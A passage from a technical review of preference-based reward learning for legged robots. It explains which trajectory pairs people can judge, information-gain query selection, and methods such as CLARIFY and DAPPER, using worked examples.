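where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the true returns and $\epsilon$ is a similarity threshold. The rule comes from an earlier benchmark called B-Pref. Difficulty in such an experiment depends on the returns by definition, so the experiment cannot show whether returns predict difficulty for people. The rule also assumes that people need a larger difference to tell two good trajectories apart. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, returns of 100 and 95 get a random answer, while 20 and 15 get a correct one.

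### Asking which pair is easier

A more direct approach is to ask the person about difficulty. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *distinguishability query*, which shows the person two pairs of trajectories. The person says which pair is easier to distinguish, then gives a preference for that pair only.

Let $u$ be the value the person places on a trajectory. If they find A and B easier to tell apart than C and D, and then prefer A to B, the answer implies that

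$$u(A) - u(B) > |u(C) - u(D)|$$

An ordinary query shows only that $u(A)$ is greater than $u(B)$. The distinguishability query also shows that the person's preference for A over B is stronger than their preference between C and D, whichever of those two they prefer.

Suppose a person has an ideal height somewhere in the allowed range of 25 to 65 cm. They see two pairs of level robots, A and B at 45 and 53 cm, and C and D at 29 and 61 cm. They find the first pair easier to judge and prefer A. The preference alone implies that the ideal is below 49 cm, the midpoint of A and B. The comparison of pairs narrows the range much further. If the ideal were 40 cm, C and D would be 11 and 21 cm off, a difference of 10 cm, while A and B would differ by only 8 cm, so the second pair would have been easier. Repeating this calculation for every allowed height leaves only ideals between 41 and 47 cm. One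 answer has narrowed the range from 40 cm to 6 cm, even though the person would probably have answered "Can't decide" to an ordinary query about C and D.

The strength of a preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot can trot steadily or use a faster gait that the person likes better but that ends in a fall one time in five. Let the value of the fast gait without a fall be 1, the fall 0 and the steady trot $u$. The fast gait is worth 0.8 on average, so the robot should use it only if $u$ is below 0.8. Ordinary queries can establish the order of the three outcomes but not $u$. If the person finds the trot and the fall easier to rank than the two successful gaits, then $u > 1 - u$, so $u$ is above 0.5. Further queries with outcomes of intermediate value could narrow the range of $u$.

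Feng and colleagues combine the new query with a method for selecting questions that balances how informative each one is against how easy it is to answer. They tested this approach on benchmarks in which simulated robots move or manipulate objects. According to the summary of *Comparing Comparisons*, it learned faster than previous methods and asked questions that people found easier. The advantage was clearest in classical control tasks, where the strength of a preference affects which policy is best.

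The person has to watch four clips instead of two, which is a real cost. Suppose each pair takes 7 seconds and the person can decide any given pair with probability $p$, independently of the other. An ordinary query costs $7/p$ seconds per label on average. A distinguishability query yields a label if the person can decide at least one of the pairs, so each label costs

$$\frac{14}{1 - (1-p)^2} = \frac{7}{p} \cdot \frac{2}{2 - p}$$

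At an answer rate of 40%, that is 21.9 seconds compared with 17.5. The second factor is always above 1, so under these assumptions the method never produces preference labels faster. Its advantage must come from the information about strength and fewer wrong answers.

The instructions also need careful wording. Someone asked which pair is "easier to distinguish" may choose the robots at 29 and 61 cm because they look very different. Asking "In which pair is it easier to say which robot is better?" would avoid this. Even then, the answer only ranks the two pairs. If both are nearly impossible to judge, the person still has to call one of them easier.

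*Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) found this problem in a related task, where people said which of two images was harder to classify. Annotators gave these comparisons an average difficulty rating of 0.56 when both images were hard, but 0.16 and 0.17 for two other types of pair. This did little harm to the algorithm, which needed a hard image and could use either one. The difficulty matters more in a distinguishability query, because the person must then state a preference within a pair they can barely judge, so a "neither" button would help.

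### Response times and agreement between annotators

People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so the time an answer takes is evidence of how easy the pair was. A standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model. While a person looks at two options, noisy evidence accumulates in their mind until it reaches a boundary on one side, and they choose that side. A larger difference between the options makes the evidence drift faster in the right direction. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing the better option follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average decision time for a difference in score $s$, relative to a pair with no difference, is

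$$\frac{\tanh(s/2)}{s/2}$$

The table again sets the difference in score at ten times the gap.

| Gap | Person is right | Decision time, relative to a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.141 | 80% | 86% |
| 0.283 | 94% | 63% |
| 0.424 | 99% | 46% |
| 0.566 | 99.7% | 35% |

Between the last two rows, accuracy hardly changes but decision time falls by almost a quarter. Response times could therefore show which of two easy pairs is easier, even when the person always chooses correctly.

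Real response times also include watching the videos and pressing the button, which makes the pattern harder to see. Practice and screen design also affect response times. *FARPLS* (2024), which describes a system for labelling pairs of robot trajectories, reports a learning curve for the average time per pair, so the times for early and late answers are not directly comparable. Participants who used the system also found it significantly easier to establish criteria for judging than those who used a baseline interface.

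Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with such confounders by comparing response times only within similar groups of answers, called *strata*. If one annotator takes 2 seconds for hard pairs and another takes 4 seconds for easy ones, pooling their times would be misleading, but the order of each person's own times may still be informative. The method works as follows:

1. It divides the answers into strata, for example one per annotator.
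2. Within each stratum, it ranks the comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest.
3. It adds an "anchor" with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
4. It trains the reward model so that the predicted differences between winners and losers follow this ranking.

Let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the predicted differences, each calculated as the winner's score minus the loser's, in order from the fastest answer to the slowest. The probability of the whole ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists:

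$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is the anchor, since $e^0 = 1$. Suppose three answers took 2, 4 and 6 seconds and the reward model predicts differences of 2, 1 and 0.5. The ranking has a probability of 0.18. If the model had predicted 1, 2 and 0.5, with a larger difference for the 4-second answer than for the 2-second one, the probability would be 0.10, so training would push those two differences towards the observed order. A negative difference, which means the model scores the losing trajectory higher, also lowers the probability because it falls below the anchor. With a single answer in a stratum, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry.

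In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, *ResponseRank* matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Its advantage shrank when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so the times contributed information. A method that assumed an exact formula linking time to preference strength did worse than one that ignored time, because it did not account for the different speeds.

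Response times from real people were a poor signal of preference strength when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers from 227 crowdworkers. They suspect this is because the times also included rating the strength of each preference, judging several categories and writing justifications. A robot interface with three buttons would give less noisy times, but nobody has yet shown that they would be reliable enough. The robot-control experiments with *ResponseRank* used the simulated difference in return as the signal of strength instead of human response times. The policies generally improved, though often by less than the margin of error.

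Agreement between annotators worked better. MultiPref has four annotations for each comparison, and ranking comparisons by agreement raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. This ranking matched Bradley-Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking people directly whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

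Agreement between annotators is a poor measure of discriminability when someone trains a robot to their own taste, because there is only one annotator. Asking other people wouldn't solve this, since people with different tastes may disagree about a pair that each finds easy to judge. For example, one may care mainly about height and another about a level body. Agreement often can't be measured in large datasets either, because they typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, according to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025).

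Agreement also stops rising once everyone makes the same choice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives the example of a text with an obvious spelling error and a text with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer a correct version to either text, although the second fault is far more serious. This is a problem for measuring preference strength, but less of a problem for measuring discriminability, because both comparisons are easy to judge.

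Response times and agreement are available only after people have answered, so the software can't use them directly to decide whether to show a new pair. *ResponseRank* uses them to train a reward model whose predicted differences better reflect the strength of preferences, which could improve the reward-difference estimate for pairs nobody has seen. However, the method discards ties, which are the clearest evidence of a small difference.

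### Checking an estimator

Kadokawa and colleagues report how many queries the annotator could decide under their complete method, but not how well the discriminator predicted individual answers. To test that, an experimenter would set aside some queries, record the estimator's predictions and compare them with people's responses. The experimenter should choose these queries at random. If the estimator chose them, they would include few pairs it predicted to be hard, so the test would not reveal which ones it had wrongly ruled out. Some of the policies should also be new to the estimator. Otherwise it could do well by memorizing that a particular policy, such as one that makes the robot crouch, always loses.

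An estimator is well calibrated if people decide about 80% of the queries for which it predicts 0.8. With 50 such queries, the measured rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a result of 50% would be cause for concern, but 74% would not. However, if a person decides 70% of all queries, an estimator that always predicts 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between pairs. Its average squared error, known as the Brier score, is 0.21, and a useful estimator has to score lower.

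Reward differences have no fixed scale, so they need a different test or a conversion into probabilities. For simulations, where the true values are known, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the *Pearson Distance Correlation*:

$$\text{Corr}\big(|u(A) - u(B)|,\; |\hat{u}(A) - \hat{u}(B)|\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true value of a trajectory, $\hat{u}$ is the value the reward model predicts, and the correlation is over random pairs. A result of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about the size of the differences. With the simulated annotator from *DAPPER*, the first term is the gap. Doubling every predicted score leaves the correlation unchanged. So does reversing every sign, so a reward model with every preference backwards can still get a perfect result. The experimenter therefore has to report label accuracy as well.

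Results should be reported separately for each person, because an average can hide errors. Suppose an estimator predicts 0.7 for a group of queries, and one person decides 95% of them while another decides 45%. The average matches the prediction at 70%, but the estimate is wrong for both people. A simple remedy is to keep a shared estimate of which pairs are harder and adjust its overall level to fit each person's answers.

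The 525 answers from the human test in *DAPPER* would be enough for a first check. An experimenter could train the discriminator on one participant's first 10 answers, then the first 30, then the first 60, and test it each time on the same final 45. This would show how many answers the discriminator needs before it predicts better than a baseline that uses only the person's average answer rate, and whether that number is small enough to be useful in a task that takes only a few hundred queries.

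## Choosing pairs that are both answerable and informative

Software that can estimate which pairs a person will be able to judge must still choose which of them to ask about. A good query has an answer that the software can't predict but the person can easily give. Answers can reduce the *learner's uncertainty* about the reward, but the *person's uncertainty* about which button to press would remain even if the software had an exact model of the person's ideal.

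Suppose the software has narrowed a person's ideal to a level body at a height of either 37 or 53 cm, with equal probability. Asking the person to compare those two heights would probably show which one they want. The answer to a comparison between 44 and 46 cm would be just as hard for the software to predict, but mostly because the person could hardly tell which is better.

### Why disagreement between reward models can confuse people

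A common way to measure the learner's uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same answers and find the pairs on which their predictions differ most. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* uses the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. If three models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the standard deviation is 0.33. If all three give it 50%, the standard deviation is zero, so this method avoids pairs to which every model gives even odds.

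Even so, *Few-Shot Preference Learning* reports that the selected pairs often looked identical to people. A likely reason is that people watch a video, while the reward models receive numbers such as joint positions. A barely visible difference between two trajectories can produce a large difference in score, and models with little training may disagree about which trajectory scores higher.

The problem can also get worse during training. People answer easy pairs consistently, so the models soon agree about them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about pairs that the answers haven't settled, including those that people can't judge. If the software discards a "Can't decide" answer, the models still disagree about that pair, and a similar one may come up in the next round.

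The researchers responded by letting people skip queries and by choosing more pairs at random. In their simulated tests, disagreement selection improved performance on some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, but made no difference on others. A program answered every query in those tests, so the results don't account for the drawbacks of pairs that a person can't judge.

### From volume removal to information gain

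Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a more basic flaw in an earlier criterion called volume removal. This method starts with many possible reward functions, each weighted by how plausible it is. After each answer, the software multiplies every function's weight by the probability of that answer under that function. Volume removal chooses the query expected to reduce the total weight most.

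The flaw appears when both clips are identical. Every reward function then gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer halves every weight. The total weight falls by half, but the reward functions' relative plausibility doesn't change. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no query can score higher than this useless one. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query usually stops at a local optimum, which may be a more informative pair.

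Their replacement, *information gain*, measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the reward. For a query $Q$, an answer $q$ and reward weights $w$, it is

$$I(q; w \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, given everything the software has learned so far. The second is the uncertainty the person would have on average if the software knew their reward function. Subtracting it leaves the part of the uncertainty that an answer can resolve.

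The table applies both criteria to the person whose ideal height is either 37 or 53 cm. As in earlier examples, the difference in score is ten times the gap.

| Pair | Volume removed | Total uncertainty | Person's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two level robots at 45 cm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Level robots at 44 and 46 cm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Level robots at 37 and 53 cm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
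| Two robots at 45 cm, one level and one tilted by 8 degrees | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

Volume removal scores the first three pairs equally because it uses only the overall prediction, which is 50% for each. Information gain strongly favours the third. It also rules out the last pair, which is easy for the person to judge but gives the software no information, since both possible ideals predict the same answer.

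Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that clears plates from a table. The person's preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s. Volume removal may select 4.9 and 5.1 m/s as the pair to compare, because the answer would cut the range in half. A choice between 2 and 8 m/s would also halve the range, since the midpoint is the same, but it is much easier to make. If the person's ideal is 3 m/s, the speeds in the first pair are off by 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, and those in the second by 1 and 5 m/s.

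In a user study, 15 people answered questions chosen by both criteria on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people did so on a real Fetch robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each criterion, without knowing which criterion had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. They also reported fewer information-gain pairs they could not tell apart, a difference that was statistically significant on the two simulated tasks. After the simulated tasks, participants compared the best trajectory under each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

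This is good evidence against volume removal, but the study did not include randomly chosen questions. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection. Much of the improvement in ease may therefore come from avoiding volume removal, which favours near-identical pairs.

The same framework can determine when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a penalty for each query, for example by choosing how many bits to deduct for each second an answer takes. The software subtracts this penalty from the query's information gain and stops when even the best query has a negative result. Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping at that point is optimal, because earlier answers can only reduce the information a later one is expected to add.

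### When information gain chooses the wrong question

Some information about the reward has no effect on what the robot does. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that choosing queries by information gain aims to identify every reward parameter, although many different parameter values can produce the same behaviour. For example, if one weight matters only on stairs and the robot will work in a flat warehouse, this method could still choose queries about that weight because its value is uncertain.

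Their alternative selects the query that will make the remaining plausible reward functions agree most on something the designer cares about, such as how they rank trajectories in the warehouse. The designer chooses the measure of agreement, and information gain is one special case. In experiments that included a simulated assistive robot, this approach did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transferred to new settings. It would suit a robot that only needs to learn one good walk.

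Estimating information gain also requires an accurate model of the person. In the earlier example, three reward models gave the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. If those models are equally plausible, the formula gives an information gain of 0.35 bits, but the real gain is zero if the clips look identical to the viewer. The second term is supposed to account for the person's uncertainty, but here it comes from the same reward models that exaggerated the difference.

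This was less of a problem for Bıyık and colleagues because their reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights are limited in size. Two nearly identical clips have nearly identical features, so every possible reward function gives them about the same score. A neural network that takes in joint positions can give such clips very different scores, so the software needs separate evidence of what people can judge. People's past "Can't decide" answers are an obvious source.

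### How CLARIFY uses undecided answers

Mu and colleagues designed *CLARIFY* for offline learning, in which all the clips come from a fixed set of recordings. It uses past answers to arrange the clips on a kind of map. Clips that people can easily rank should be far apart on it, and clips that people can't rank should be close together. The method works as follows:

1. The software asks about a batch of random pairs.
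2. It trains a reward model on the decided answers and an *encoder* on all of them. The encoder is a neural network that turns each clip into a list of 16 numbers, called its *embedding*, which is the clip's position on the map.
3. It uses the distances between embeddings to find pairs that the person will probably be able to decide. From these, it picks the ones on which several reward models disagree most.
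4. It retrains both networks on the new answers and repeats the last two steps until it reaches the limit on queries.
5. It trains a policy on the recordings, using the learned reward.

Two losses shape the map. Let $\ell(z_0, z_1)$ be the distance between two clips' embeddings. The *ambiguity loss* is

$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{decided}}\big[\ell(z_0, z_1)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{undecided}}\big[\ell(z_0, z_1)\big]$$

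Minimising this loss moves the clips in decided pairs apart and the clips in undecided pairs together. However, the loss ignores which clip the person preferred, and with few answers the encoder may memorise them.

The *quadrilateral loss* adds the missing preferences by taking two decided queries at a time. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the embeddings of the winner and loser of one query, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ those of the other:

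$$L_{\text{quad}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a_1, a_2) + \ell(b_1, b_2) - \ell(a_1, b_2) - \ell(a_2, b_1)\big]$$

Combining two decided queries moves their winners together, moves their losers together and separates each winner from the other query's loser. It also makes more use of scarce answers, since 100 decided queries can form 4,950 combinations of two.

An individual combination can be misleading. A clip that beat a terrible one may be worse than a clip that lost to an excellent one, yet the quadrilateral loss treats the first as good and the second as bad. These errors should mostly average out, because better clips win more of their comparisons. Mu and colleagues checked this with 1,000 points that had values between 0 and 1, treating pairs whose values differed by less than 0.3 as undecidable. The quadrilateral loss arranged the points in a smooth progression from high values to low.

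In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, the final policy succeeded 40% of the time with neither loss, 53% with only the ambiguity loss, 62% with only the quadrilateral loss and 68% with both. The quadrilateral loss alone therefore produced most of the improvement, although results with only the ambiguity loss varied widely between runs.

To select pairs, the software sorts past queries into bins by embedding distance and calculates the share $c$ of queries in each bin that the person could decide. It then draws candidate pairs and keeps each one with a probability that depends on its bin, a method called *rejection sampling*. Each bin gets two scores, $\max(0, 2c - 1)$ and $c/(1-c)$. The software rescales each kind of score to add up to 1 across the bins, then averages the two.

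Here is an example with three bins:

| Embedding distance | Share of candidates | Share people can decide | Average score | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 20% | 0.01 | 4% |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 0.17 | 44% |
| Long | 10% | 90% | 0.82 | 53% |

People could judge which trajectory was closer to the ideal in 43% of the original candidate pairs and about 74% of the selected pairs. Almost half of the selected pairs still come from the medium bin, which keeps some variety for the disagreement step that follows.

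### What the CLARIFY experiments found

For most experiments, Mu and colleagues used the simulated annotator described earlier, which skips pairs with similar returns. With clips of 50 steps, an average reward of 1 per step and a skip setting of 0.5, it skips any pair whose returns differ by less than 25. The table shows the share of queries it could label at that setting. OPRL is the method that selects pairs by disagreement, and the plain baseline trains a similar reward model without that selection.

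| Task | *CLARIFY* | Disagreement (OPRL) | Plain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 32% | 47% |
| Hammering a nail | 63% | 13% | 50% |
| Sweeping an object | 69% | 26% | 37% |
| Simulated walking | 47% | 16% | 36% |

Disagreement selection produced the fewest usable answers on every task, as experience with real people would suggest, but it led to much better policies than the plain baseline. Its policies turned the dial successfully 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the baseline, and succeeded at hammering 15% of the time, while the baseline almost never did. A few informative answers apparently improved the policies more than a larger number of ordinary ones.

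*CLARIFY* did better still, with success rates of 78% on the dial task and 27% on the hammer task. A policy trained on the true reward did no better on the dial but reached 72% on the hammer, so better queries solved only part of the problem there. When the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, *CLARIFY* and disagreement selection performed about equally well.

Another experiment replaced rejection sampling with a rule that chose only the pairs most likely to be clear. Success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on the dial task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on the sweeping task. Mu and colleagues suspect that the selected pairs were too similar to one another. If every query compares a successful clip with a clear failure, the reward model learns to separate success from failure but not how to improve a mediocre attempt. This fits the earlier calculation that a model gains little information from an answer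 it can already predict.

The answer rate alone is therefore a poor target. Software that discards undecided answers could instead score each pair by multiplying the probability of a decision by the information that decision would provide. A pair with 0.7 bits of information and a 20% chance of a decision would score 0.14, while one with 0.3 bits and a 90% chance would score 0.27. *DAPPER*'s discriminator could supply the probability. Unlike *CLARIFY*'s two-step selection, this score would allow exceptionally high information to offset a lower chance of a decision.

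Mu and colleagues also compared their method with disagreement selection on the walking task using real answers. They labelled the queries themselves, with 100 queries per run and three runs for each method.

| Measure | *CLARIFY* | Disagreement (OPRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Final policy's return | 421 | 266 |
| Queries with a stated preference | 63% | 53% |
| Label accuracy | 87% | 67% |

Out of every 100 queries, *CLARIFY* produced about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, compared with 36 correct and 18 wrong for disagreement selection. The improvement in accuracy is more convincing than the ten-point difference in answer rate, which could easily be chance, since the rates varied by 6 to 9 points between runs.

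The simulated annotator exaggerated the difference in answer rates. On the same walking task, it could decide three times as many queries from *CLARIFY* as from disagreement selection, but the human labellers could decide only 1.2 times as many. People answered many close pairs that the program would have skipped, often wrongly. For real users, clearer pairs may help mainly by reducing mistakes, and to a lesser extent by reducing the time lost to "Can't decide".

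The human test needs repeating with independent participants, because the labellers had designed one of the methods and don't report hiding which method had chosen each pair. Three runs are also too few to estimate the size of the improvement. The better return was only about half of the 830 that a policy achieved with the true reward.

*SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs by how distinct their motion is. This should avoid clips that look identical, and it needs no record of which pairs people could decide. But distinct motion does not guarantee a clear preference, as with the robots at 29 and 61 cm. *CLARIFY* can learn from a "Can't decide" answer that such clips belong close together on its map, while a rule based only on motion would keep selecting them.

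### Telling people what to look at

Software can also make a pair easier to judge, without changing either video, by having the person compare only one feature. In the earlier example, a level robot at 29 cm tied with one at the ideal 45 cm but tilted 8 degrees. If the person judges only height, the second robot is clearly closer to the ideal.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this idea after a person has already demonstrated a task. People rarely pay equal attention to everything while demonstrating. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to stay away from a bystander. The method has four steps:

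1. The software sorts the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly and those that are irrelevant to the task.
2. It forms a starting estimate of the reward. This keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, assumes nothing about the poorly taught ones and gives the irrelevant ones weights near zero.
3. It selects queries by information gain. Most of the uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, so the pairs tend to differ in those.
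4. It tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on those.

In simulations, the new starting estimate without the explanations improved the recovered reward over standard information gain by 13% after five queries and 11% after ten. The explanations had mixed effects. When the demonstrations had taught only one feature poorly, performance with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so the answers showed how the robot should handle that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

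The results were more encouraging in a study of 12 people who knew the four goals of the coffee task. They answered ten queries for each of two versions of the task, under four conditions. The new starting estimate and the explanations each improved the recovered reward significantly, and using both improved it more. Unlike the new starting estimate alone, the explanations also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the reported workload.

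Participants did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. The software also had a correct list of the poorly taught features, which it would normally have to infer. If it inferred the wrong feature, its explanation could lead people to answer confidently a question that doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the software learns more, but have not yet tested when to do this.

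### When random selection is nearly as good

Choosing pairs carefully does not always improve results much. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot to balance the preferences of several teachers. They compared random pairs with pairs chosen for high uncertainty in the reward model, from a pool ten times larger than they needed. The uncertain pairs gave consistently but only modestly better results.

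The length of the clips mattered more. With 300 queries per teacher, clips of 1 or 35 steps led to faster learning at first, but clips of 50 steps eventually produced better policies. The researchers suggest that longer clips give the reward model more context. Longer clips also give it much more data, since 300 pairs of 50-step clips contain 30,000 steps, compared with 600 for pairs of single steps. The comparison held the number of queries constant but not the time a person would need to watch the clips. Longer clips could also give a person more to remember and more trade-offs to weigh.

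These comparisons used scripted teachers on one task, so they don't show whether people would find either set of pairs easier to judge. Near-ties are no harder than other pairs for a scripted teacher, which gave uncertainty selection an advantage it would not have with people, yet its benefit was still modest. Random selection might even do better with real users if the uncertain pairs led to many more mistakes and "Can't decide" answers.

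Random selection also had a varied pool of clips to draw from. Before the first query, *LEMUR* rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, and the queries come from that early experience. Random pairs would be much less useful if every clip came from nearly the same policy. Better selection would not help much in that case, because it can only choose among motions the robot has already produced.

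## Training policies whose behaviour is easy to tell apart

Kadokawa and colleagues attribute the lack of variety in a robot's clips to *policy bias*. When each new policy starts from the previous policy's parameters and changes them only slightly during training, successive policies behave alike and the robot rarely tries anything new.

Suppose the ideal is a level body at 45 cm, the robot walks level at 29 cm, and each round of training raises it by 2 cm. The gap between one policy and the next is only 0.035. Even at the "Small" threshold of 0.2, the simulated annotator can't rank two level robots below the target until their heights differ by more than 11.3 cm, which takes six rounds. A method that compares two runs of the same policy gives the annotator even smaller differences to judge. If the annotator can't decide any of the queries, the reward model gets no new labels. Nothing then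 pushes the next policy to move differently, the next queries are just as hard, and training can stall completely.

### How DAPPER produces new behaviour

*DAPPER* trains a new policy from scratch in every round and keeps the finished policies for comparison. A round works as follows:

1. The software gives a new policy random parameters and trains it for 300 updates. In each update, 128 simulated robots walk for 128 steps. That makes about 4.9 million steps per policy, or 27 hours of walking at 50 steps a second.
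2. It chooses an earlier policy, records a trajectory from each of the two, and shows the pair to the annotator. It does this ten times, always with the new policy on one side.
3. It refits the reward model to the decided answers and the discriminator to all the answers.
4. It stores the new policy with the earlier ones and starts the next round with the updated reward.

The software treats each answer as a judgement of two whole policies, although the annotator sees only one clip of each. This is reasonable for a robot that holds a steady posture, but it would be riskier for a policy that sometimes walks well and sometimes stumbles, because a single clip could misrepresent it.

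A policy trained from scratch doesn't inherit the previous policy's parameters, but it still learns from a similar reward. If ten new answers hardly change the reward model, the new policy may learn much the same walk as the last one. *DAPPER* therefore also rewards each new policy for behaviour that is easy to rank against that of the old ones.

### The reward for being easy to judge

The robot's reward at each step is a weighted average of two terms:

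$$r = (1 - \beta)\,R^H + \beta\,R^D$$

$R^H$ is the reward model's score. $R^D$ is the discriminator's predicted probability that a person could rank the new policy against an earlier one, averaged over all earlier policies. Kadokawa and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.6, which weights discriminability more heavily than the person's preference.

How much each term matters in practice depends on the scale of the reward model's scores as well as on these weights. $R^D$ always lies between 0 and 1, but the scores have no fixed scale. Preference would dominate if the scores differed by 10 between a good step and a bad one, while discriminability would dominate if they differed by 0.1.

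The discriminator is also symmetric, so a clearly worse policy earns as much from $R^D$ as a clearly better one. Suppose the only earlier policy walks level at 37 cm. A perfect new policy would have a gap of 0.141 from it. A new policy that crouches at 25 cm with a tilt of 10 degrees, which is as far from the ideal as this task allows, would have a gap of 0.566. At a threshold of 0.3, the annotator could rank only the crouching policy against the earlier one, so an accurate discriminator would give the crouching policy a probability near 1 and the perfect policy a probability near 0. With $\beta = 0.6$, the perfect policy earns more overall only if the reward model scores it at least 1.5 higher per step.

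Averaging over all the earlier policies limits the damage, as the table shows for the same two candidates and an accurate discriminator.

| Earlier policies | $R^D$ for a perfect policy | $R^D$ for the crouching policy |
|---|---|---|
| One at 37 cm | 0 | 1 |
| One at 37 cm, one crouching | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One at 37 cm, two crouching | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One at 37 cm, two crouching, five nearly perfect | 0.25 | 0.75 |

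After one bad policy, the term no longer favours another bad one, and after two it favours the perfect policy. The bad policies are also of some use, because they give the annotator easy comparisons that the reward model can learn from. But once several good policies have accumulated, the term again rewards the robot for moving away from the ideal, and only the preference term counteracts this. This may be why Kadokawa and colleagues found that a higher $\beta$ broadened exploration but too high a value worsened convergence.

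The discriminator learns from complete trajectories, but the software calculates $R^D$ at every step from only the part of the run completed so far. Early in a run, that part can show a steady posture, which is visible almost at once, but not the rhythm of a gait, which takes at least one full cycle to show.

### The sampling rule hardly selects

*DAPPER* also uses the discriminator to choose which earlier policy to compare with the new one. A coefficient $\alpha$, with a published value of 0.001, controls how strongly this choice favours pairs that the annotator can probably judge.

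A rule of this kind normally gives each candidate a weight of $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the discriminator's probability. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the weights range only from 1 to 1.001, so the software would be 0.1% more likely to choose a policy that is certain to produce a decision than one that never could, which is almost the same as choosing at random. An $\alpha$ of 1 would make it 2.7 times as likely, and an $\alpha$ of 5 about 148 times. Kadokawa and colleagues report that a higher coefficient favours easy pairs more strongly, which fits a rule that multiplies by $\alpha$. If the rule divided by $\alpha$ instead, a value of 0.001 would make the software pick the easiest pair nearly every time.

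The software also never uses the same pair of policies in two queries. With ten queries a round, it has to pair each new policy with nearly every earlier one until it has stored well over ten policies, so any selection rule would have few pairs to choose from in the early rounds.

In the researchers' own test, raising $\alpha$ increased the share of queries the annotator could decide, but a large value produced comparisons that were too similar, and lowering it moderately made learning more efficient. *CLARIFY* showed the same pattern when it selected only the clearest pairs. Since changing $\alpha$ visibly affected the results, the researchers presumably either tried values far above 0.001 or applied the rule to the discriminator's raw score, which can lie well outside the range from 0 to 1. If the printed formula and value are both right, the recommended setting has little effect on which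 queries are selected, and *DAPPER*'s gains probably come from the policies it trains.

### Results with the simulated robot

Kadokawa and colleagues tested *DAPPER* on a simulated ANYmal against several methods that train a single policy. Their baseline compares clips from different runs of that policy. SURF adds the automatic labels described earlier. PEBBLE starts with unsupervised exploration and rescores old experience whenever the reward model changes. Each method had five runs, and each run could use up to 2,000 queries to bring a policy within 0.02 of the target.

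*DAPPER* needed the fewest queries at all three thresholds in the posture task, and the researchers say it needs about a tenth as many as earlier approaches. At the "Large" threshold, *DAPPER* without the discriminability reward needed over three times as many queries as the full method. The single-policy methods never reached the target posture. The researchers counted each failed run as 2,000 queries, so averages that include failures understate the true difference.

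Another variant, "Distance Maximization", replaced the discriminability reward with the average distance between the new policy's features and those of earlier policies. The published formula has a minus sign in front, which would reward policies for being alike, but the variant's name suggests this is a misprint. At "Large", only this variant and the full method produced enough decidable queries to get close to the target, but the variant converged less well.

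Pushing features apart does not necessarily widen the gap. Suppose the ideal height is 45 cm and the earlier policy walks level at 29 cm, which is 16 cm too low. The level robot that differs most from it in height stands at 65 cm, but that is 20 cm too high, so the gap is only 0.071. A level robot at the ideal height would give a gap of 0.283. An accurate discriminator would therefore favour the ideal height here, while distance maximisation would favour the top of the range.

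The posture task is particularly hard for distance maximisation because its ideal lies exactly in the middle of both ranges. The reward for distance grows towards the edges, so the robot has to give up some of that reward to settle on the target. The variant might do better with a target near an edge, such as the crawling gait's body height of 30 cm.

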